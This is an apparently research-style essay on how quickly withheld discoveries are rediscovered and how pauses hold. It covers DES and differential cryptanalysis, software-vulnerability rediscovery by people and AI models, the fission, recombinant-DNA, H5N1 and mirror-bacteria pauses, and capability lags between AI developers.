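The longest well-dated gap also comes from cryptography. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which American banks and government offices used for decades. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*, which compares how pairs of related messages change during encryption. They strengthened DES against it. The National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, asked IBM to keep the technique secret. According to the journalist Steven Levy, the agency already knew about it.

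Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the attack publicly in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM had found it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it. He explained that describing how they designed the cipher would have revealed the attack, which also worked against many other ciphers.

This delay is surprising because the government had published an important clue in 1975, when it released the full details of DES. Outside experts closely studied the cipher's unexplained number tables. The tables made the cipher stronger against an attack these experts didn't know about, but many of them suspected that the NSA had weakened it. The number of people looking for a discovery can stay low even when the evidence is public. In the 1970s there were few academic cryptographers, and many of the best were excited about public-key methods.

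Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret protected DES but left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. Japanese engineers published a cipher, FEAL, in 1987 that turned out to be so weak against the technique that anyone who already knew it could have broken the cipher.

| Discovery | First known discovery | Next one, apparently independent | Gap | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Landau, 1934 | About 1 year | Landau did not publish |
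| Outer radiation belt | Soviet rockets, 1959 | NASA, 1961 | 2 years | The Soviet result was in print |
| Key idea of the hydrogen bomb | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union, 1954 | 3 years | Possible espionage |
| NP-completeness | Cook, 1971 | Levin, 1973 | Up to 2 years | Levin may have had it earlier |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Almost 7 years | Merkle had a version in 1974 |
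| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3.4 years | None known |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2.8 years | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years | The NSA may have been first |

Six of the eight gaps are between one and four years. Clancy suggested a rediscovery rate of 10% a year for important ideas, which would give a typical wait of between six and seven years, so these cases look faster. But they are famous cases, and the list includes only research that somebody repeated.

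### Flaws in software before AI

Studies of software flaws avoid part of this problem, because researchers can start with a collection of flaws and count how many of them other people also find. A flaw that lets an attacker into a system is called a *vulnerability*. Some people who find vulnerabilities report them so that the maker can fix them, while others, including intelligence agencies, keep them for later use.

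In 2017 two groups estimated how often different people find the same software vulnerabilities. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND obtained records of more than 200 vulnerabilities that a private group had kept secret. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a typical stockpile. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities reported in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

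Part of the difference arises because RAND's figure leaves out rediscoveries by anyone who also kept quiet, such as a rival agency, and so is probably too low. The vulnerabilities in the other study came from popular programs whose makers often paid for reports, which attracted many people to the same code. The private group also had a reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find.

RAND also estimated that a vulnerability remained undisclosed for 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, outsiders would have to disclose about 14% of the stockpile each year to produce that average, well above 5.7%, so a single yearly rate evidently cannot describe the whole collection. Still, both figures suggest that an agency in 2017 could expect most of its secrets to last at least a few years.

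### AI systems looking for the same flaws

These rates date from before large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could search real software for vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of this research, finds that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and repair real vulnerabilities without human help. Within months, models that anyone can download could also discover and confirm them. Many more people can now search the same code, often with the same few models.

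When someone reports a vulnerability in open-source software, the maintainers usually keep it private for days or weeks while they prepare a fix, a period known as an embargo. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before embargoes had ended. He cited this in support of another developer's suggestion that everyone should treat a flaw found by a language model as already public.

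Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a program that lets different kinds of computer share files, were being reported more than once. This is one developer's impression, and he did not say how close together the reports were. But the figure is well above the 2017 estimates, and many of the duplicates must have arrived before a fix was public, since people have little reason to report a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed.

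Another contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), however, had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If other people were also reporting a third of that project's flaws, the chance of twelve reports without a duplicate would be less than 1%. Either the duplicate rate varies widely between projects or the maintainers had not finished checking.

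Experiments allow a more careful count of rediscoveries. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE, the AI security company that employs the researchers, had already found in eight projects. The models received the files containing the flaws but no description of them. A finding counted as a match only if the model identified the same code, cause, attack and effect. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85.

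Cheap models can therefore repeat most of what a specialised system has found, at least when they are told where to look. That was substantial help, because an outsider would normally have to search the whole project. Four passes found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than a single pass. The models also missed different flaws. One pass from each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four passes from the best one. This makes rediscovery more likely than if every AI system missed the same flaws.

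The results depended heavily on the kind of software. Of the 21 flaws that every model found when it had extra background on the code, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found were in C, the language of much of the internet's basic infrastructure. The median model found only 31% of the flaws in C code.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got much lower figures when they tested three other models on six difficult flaws in C programs, all linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The models were again given the right files, and each had three attempts at each flaw. They succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts, five of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models often settled on another plausible flaw in the same file. However, the version codes show that the other two models dated from May and July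 2025, so the test is weak evidence of how quickly a rival with an up-to-date model would have repeated Mythos Preview's work.

Both experiments used flaws that were already public. To measure the risk to a secret stockpile, somebody would need to run AI systems on software with vulnerabilities that only a few people knew about, then count how many of those vulnerabilities the systems found. The closest published test covers a single flaw. According to PentesterLab (2026), Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on a vulnerability in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before anyone had published it. One autonomous agent worked for almost twelve hours and missed it. Leading models found it on some attempts but not others.

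A smaller model running on Zhang's own equipment found the flaw every time, because a simple program made it go through the code file by file. Someone who already knew about the flaw could have tested the leading models, seen them miss it, and concluded that the secret was fairly safe. But the rediscovery rate could have risen sharply as soon as others adopted the same search method, even if nobody released a better model.

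## Cases in which scientists held back

GCHQ and IBM kept their discoveries secret to protect an advantage. In a few other cases, scientists have held back because they feared what their results might lead to. Four of these are well documented: nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, recombinant DNA in 1974, bird flu experiments from 2012, and mirror bacteria since 2024. For each, we can say how many groups could do the work, who agreed to hold back and for how long, how they used the time, and what ended the restraint.

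### Szilard's appeal in 1939

Leo Szilard first proposed restraint in 1935, two years after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent.

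The discovery of fission made the question urgent in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if uranium atoms released neutrons when they split, which could then split further atoms. The French physicists and Fermi assumed that laboratories everywhere were testing this. Weart found that only two groups were, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris and the one around Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University in New York. An agreement to withhold results would have needed only these two groups, but the attempt to reach one failed.

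When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the work secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

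By then the Columbia group had found the same thing. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who reluctantly asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear they would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

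Two leading British physicists promptly promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted it would work, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The French replied around 5 April that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported a similar result from Washington. Szilard explained the next day that the report was mistaken and that the Washington group had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron emission. Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish anyway.

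Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle, and he and his colleagues also had practical reasons to publish. They might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, if somebody else published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and they expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

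The Columbia group then released its papers, which it had held for about three weeks while it spent most of that time negotiating. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French figure convinced many physicists that one could work. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

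Neither group could have suppressed the finding alone, so Hinton's excuse would have been true for either of them, but not for both together. They could have suppressed it jointly, at least for a while, because nobody else was doing the experiment. How long a third group would have taken is unknown, but it might not have been very long, because newspapers were already discussing chain reactions.

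### The censorship of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American physicists continued. At a meeting in April 1940, Szilard asked a government committee to do something about secrecy, and an admiral there suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld one of his own papers, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Weart thinks publishing it would have greatly stimulated research in other countries. He may be overstating its importance, since physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union were reaching the same conclusion at about the same time, some of them using the four-factor formula. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo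 fission.

Two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium in the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940. They hadn't seen that it had anything to do with fission, so they didn't keep it secret. Voluntary secrecy depends on scientists recognising which of their results are dangerous, and even experts in the field, as these two were, can fail to do so.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers, and he expected to publish those later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission.

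Breit's plan was much like the one that had failed the year before. But the German army was now defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also had an official position, whereas Szilard had no job in 1939. The physicists' censorship lasted until government secrecy replaced it, and the public learned the outline of the work only in August 1945.

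Breit's committee restrained publication but not research, and its members' colleagues used the time to build an atomic bomb. If the discovery to be delayed was the bomb, this was not a case of restraint, because the aim was to make sure that Germany did not build one first.

A sudden halt in publication can also alert a rival who knows what a field used to publish. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery about uranium that he had helped make two years earlier. He found almost nothing on fission and noticed that the best-known people in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research the previous autumn, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive.

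### Whether secrecy steered Germany to heavy water

The biggest claim made for the 1940 censorship concerns a single measurement. The reactors physicists were planning needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were carbon (as graphite) and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to withhold it.

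German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Three people had withheld Fermi's figure, and Weart writes that if it had appeared in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) disputes the usual account of the German decision, in which the physicist Walther Bothe bungled an experiment in January 1941 by leaving air gaps between his graphite bricks and overlooking impurities. Park and colleagues simulated his experiment on a computer and compared the results with the wartime reports. The figures below are in millibarns, a measure of how readily an atom absorbs neutrons.

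| Measurement or estimate | Neutron absorption |
|---|---|
| Carbon, Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Carbon, Anderson and Fermi, 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Carbon, Bothe, 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, by a German estimate | 7.8 |
| Bothe's graphite, corrected by Park and colleagues | 7.7 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | About 3.2 |

Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that his graphite was a poor moderator. It came from Siemens, the best German supplier, but it contained more boron than any graphite Fermi's team considered, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the boron within a few months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that impurities were part of the problem but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

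The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and giving graphite the highest priority in war production. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

Secrecy therefore probably did not decide the matter. Publishing Fermi's figure would have confirmed a value that Werner Heisenberg, a leading member of the German project, had already predicted. It would also have warned Bothe, months before his experiment, that a high reading probably meant impure graphite. German physicists might then have started looking for purer material in 1940, when the army was more patient, but they would still have needed the coke. Weart's claim may be truer of the British and Soviet physicists, who also paid little attention to carbon at first, but they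 were not the people Szilard most wanted to keep the figure from.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned how to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected in 1971. By 1974 the methods were easy enough for dozens of laboratories to use, and that number was growing.

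In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment and think carefully before starting a third. The signatories included most of the people who had developed the methods, so they had more to lose from a pause than anyone else. In the letter, they explained that the pause would give the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) time to write safety rules and allow for an international meeting on the risks early the following year.

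About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They ranked experiments by risk and agreed that most could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that would have trouble surviving outside a laboratory. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The general pause had lasted seven months, and no biologist is known to have broken it. It ended because biologists had done what they set out to do, which was to assess the risks and agree on precautions. NIH issued detailed rules in June 1976 and began relaxing them in 1979, as experiments continued without causing any known harm.

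The rules were harder to keep than the pause, because by then several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later had to repeat the work. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a British government laboratory that had the strict containment it needed to work on the human gene. The company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building its gene chemically, and it produced human insulin first.

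Berg and his colleagues wanted to prevent accidents, and Asilomar's organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that applied the new genetics to weapons. So even if every laboratory that publishes its results behaves well, that is poor evidence of how secret laboratories behave.

### The bird flu experiments

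The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Both groups submitted papers that August. Their work coincided partly because NIH was funding both groups and flu researchers had been debating for years whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic.

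In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. The next month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review the rules. Only a handful of laboratories had the skills and secure facilities to do the research, and these researchers led most of them.

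Governments needed longer than 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of experts, the United States wrote a policy on research that could be misused, and the advisory board changed its mind about the papers. Both papers appeared in full, in May and June 2012. The researchers had stopped new experiments but still published the ones that had caused the alarm, so the pause did not slow the spread of the original discovery. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, saying that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

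The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at government laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. This halted 21 projects, but NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, wrote a new review system, and lifted the pause in December 2017. By early 2019 both Fouchier and Kawaoka had permission to resume.

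The argument has continued, and the rules have changed repeatedly. A stricter American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The officials took more than fourteen months to do so. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that makes a microbe more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society.

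Unlike the earlier pauses, this ban isn't set to end when a particular task is finished, although officials must review the policy at least every four years. It also doesn't stop privately funded research, which the government says it would need new legislation to do. Some infectious disease experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, the ban could delay work on defences against disease as well as dangerous discoveries.

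### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria might not recognise it, so it could cause untreatable infections and spread through the environment.

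Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, although some scientists have wanted to. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* describes a $3 million American grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build mirror cells. In the same year, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began supporting research on biological risks, including those of mirror life, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had received the 2019 grant, published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

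Scientists lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, compared with giving up gene splicing. Researchers want mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make drugs last longer. But according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without mirror bacteria, which would have few other benefits. The incentive to make the bacteria could still grow. John Glass, one of the 38, says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

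Since 2024, the scientists have mainly held meetings and looked for points at which research should stop. Many see the mirror ribosome as a possible red line. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, so a working mirror version would be a large step towards a mirror cell. Others think it would be a useful tool for making drugs and would still leave a mirror cell far off. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome. He added that research was already eroding some of the possible lines.

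Scientists also disagree about the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), some participants said that much of the evidence needed to judge the threat was missing, and one thought it was too early to choose ways of reducing it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for safe experiments on some of these questions, and the results could strengthen the case for restraint or end it.

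Governments and funders have begun to turn the call into rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and ECOticias reports that two American funders have said they won't pay for work to create mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct as a step towards government action. The American policy of July 2026 includes the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban but still allows purely computational research in most cases.

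It isn't clear how many people still want to make a mirror cell. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no research groups were known to be working on one. In the same month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that some laboratories had stated that they aimed to make one, and that some scientists might try despite the risks. Both can be true, since a laboratory can have a goal that it isn't yet working towards.

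Kalra and colleagues think that secrecy can't work here, because the materials and skills are too widespread. They want the United States to cooperate openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. Breit's committee took nearly the opposite approach, hiding what it knew from rivals while its colleagues continued their research.

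The call has now held for two years, but this is very weak evidence that it works. Experts thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gave a range of ten to thirty years in November 2026, so there would be no mirror bacteria today even if nobody had objected. Several researchers abandoned a goal they had funding to pursue, which is better evidence because it shows that the warning changed what some of the most capable people did.

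### Why some pauses held

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Who held back | How long | Use of the time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two | One, briefly | About three weeks | Negotiation | The other group published |
| Fission, 1940 | Several | American physicists and journals | Until official secrecy took over | Building a bomb | Disclosure in August 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens | Apparently all who published | Seven months | Ranking risks, planning rules | Agreement at Asilomar |
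| H5N1, voluntary | A handful | 39 researchers at first | One year | Reviewing policy and safety | The researchers' decision |
| H5N1, funding | A handful in the US | The US government | Three years and two months | Risk study, new review system | New review system |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Former front-runners, some funders | Two years so far | Studying risks, debating red lines | Still in force |

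Restraint seems to have lasted longer when few groups could do the work and they had little to gain from continuing. The flu researchers fit this pattern. The recombinant DNA pause involved far more laboratories and much larger rewards, and lasted only seven months. But its organisers had planned a short pause, so the difference may reflect their aims more than biologists' willingness to wait.

Having few groups was clearly not enough to secure restraint in 1939. Joliot-Curie expected to lose credit and funding if he waited, even though Weisskopf's plan would have recorded who was first. The plan also had no end date. It asked physicists to wait until they were certain that publication would do no harm, which could have taken years with a war approaching.

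Having a stated task helped the pauses of 1974 and 2012, because those who paused knew what they were waiting for. The task may also be why those pauses ended, since waiting is hard to justify once the rules are written. The later pauses in the table all ended because the scientists or officials who had imposed them decided to end them, not because someone else broke the pause and made the withheld discovery. A pause will therefore probably last longer if its task takes a long time or requires resolving the danger itself.

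It also mattered who proposed the restraint. Berg and the flu researchers were proposing to stop their own work, and so were some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria. In 1939 the proposal came from people the French hardly knew. But leaders of a field can't bind everyone in it, and some of the scientists who gave the mirror bacteria warning wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint would not be enough without lasting policy.

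### The missing comparison

These cases are a poor sample of attempts at restraint. They are famous because many people took part or the stakes were high. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea usually leaves no record, and if nobody else has the idea, historians have nothing to find. Failed attempts can disappear too, and Szilard's 1935 proposal is known largely because he kept his papers.

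Even a complete list of cases would not show what would have happened without restraint. No recombinant DNA experiment is known to have caused an epidemic, but this could be because the precautions worked or because the experiments were never very dangerous. The rules were later relaxed, which favours the second explanation for most experiments, though not necessarily for the few that worried Berg most.

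A pause can also delay research by more or less time than the pause itself lasts. Laboratories that stopped for seven months in 1974 could spend the time preparing, so they may have lost less than seven months. The flu projects may have lost more than three years, since researchers who lose their funding often move to other work. The ten flu and MERS projects that NIH exempted can't be used to estimate how fast the others would have gone, because NIH did not choose them at random.

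Mirror bacteria may eventually allow a better test of restraint. Biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and building a mirror cell would take much the same method with mirror-image molecules. If they succeed and those molecules become easy to make, most of the preconditions for mirror bacteria will have been met by a known date. Each year after that without a mirror bacterium would be some evidence that restraint was working, although researchers would still have to estimate how many laboratories would otherwise have tried to make one.

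## AI developers and AI systems as rival discoverers

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and outsiders run them all on the same tests. The time one company takes to match another is therefore easier to measure than the equivalent lag in the history of fission or recombinant DNA. This lag gives a rough idea of how long one company's restraint could delay an AI capability. Separately, AI models could change how soon somebody repeats a withheld result in another field, such as chemistry or mathematics, even if no developer ever held back a model.

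### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, but it published a paper on the method and released the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November.

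Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size in August, before OpenAI released its own. They had followed OpenAI's paper, adapted another team's public code, and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, and withholding its own for another eleven weeks achieved very little.

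Others could also do what Gokaslan and Cohen did. That August, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish a full-size copy, but he changed his mind. Tests showed that his version was much weaker than the original. The six months therefore depended partly on other people's restraint.

They also depended on the paper, which showed anyone who wanted to copy GPT-2, from the first day, what it could do and roughly how OpenAI had made it. If OpenAI had never trained it, somebody else would have had to bet that a bigger version of a known design would write so much better. Several groups were already training larger language models, so the wait might not have been long, but the six months are poor evidence of how long it would have been.

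### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, its first *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, it hid those steps from users and withheld the details of its method. But it did say that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer.

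The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. It published the model's *weights*, the learned parameters that let anyone run a copy, and a paper on the method. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method the same day. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

DeepSeek and Moonshot would make a striking pair on a list of independent discoveries like Ogburn and Thomas's, though both had known since September that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked. That knowledge made it a much safer investment. Chinese physicists had a similar advantage when they set out to build a hydrogen bomb, because they knew that one could be built.

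The four months are also counted from the announcement, not the discovery. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had made an advance in solving school mathematics, called Q*, and later linked it to the project that became o1. If that is right, OpenAI had an early form of the idea at least fourteen months before R1 appeared. Keeping the work secret until 2024 probably gained OpenAI more time than withholding the details after the announcement did.

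### How far behind open-weight models are

Most current estimates compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since the start of the year. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

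*How far behind is open-source AI?* converts such scores into a lag in months, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It finds the earliest closed model with the same score as an open model and counts the time between them. By this method, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind, and DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, was 9.8 months behind. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, so one release can change the apparent gap a great deal.

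Epoch AI made a similar calculation for cybersecurity in October 2026, using an index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute had put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

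Developers can tune their models for well-known tests, which may make the gaps look too small. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
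| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open one, but someone deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long others will take to match it. The two periods are equal only if everybody advances at the same steady pace. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead and then improves twice as fast as its follower. After a year, the usual method gives a gap of eight months, but the follower needs another sixteen to reach the leader's present level.

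### What companies have not released

The estimates also leave out unreleased models. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science, which came from an unreleased internal model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A leading company's restraint could cause a longer delay if the company is further ahead than its products suggest, or almost no delay if a rival is already testing an equally good model.

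A leading company's nearest rival is usually another company with closed models. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a better guide to when everyone will have a capability than to when a second company will.

In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about Claude Mythos Preview irrelevant. Anthropic had not released that model, which had strong hacking abilities, to the public. AISI's figures suggest that Uren's conclusion was premature, since open models still lagged by four to seven months. But the figures are discouraging if Anthropic hoped to keep such abilities from the public for several years by acting alone.

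### Copying, shared staff and shared chips

Developers learn a lot from each other. In *distillation*, a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has said that it didn't deliberately train R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, though the web pages it used included some text from those models.

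People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and researchers behind Meta's first Llama model left to start the French company Mistral. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* calls this departure the "Mistral exodus". Many developers also buy their chips from Nvidia, so when a new generation goes on sale, several can try larger models in the same year, like research groups that have been waiting for the same instrument.

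These links have different implications for restraint. If the leader stopped, a rival that relies on distillation would have less to copy, so the delay would be longer than the present gap between them suggests. A rival that was mainly waiting for new chips would barely slow down, because the chips would arrive anyway. And if a company abandons a line of research that its staff believe in, some of them may leave and continue it elsewhere.

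### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI is now speeding up AI research, which could change all these gaps. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

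The estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

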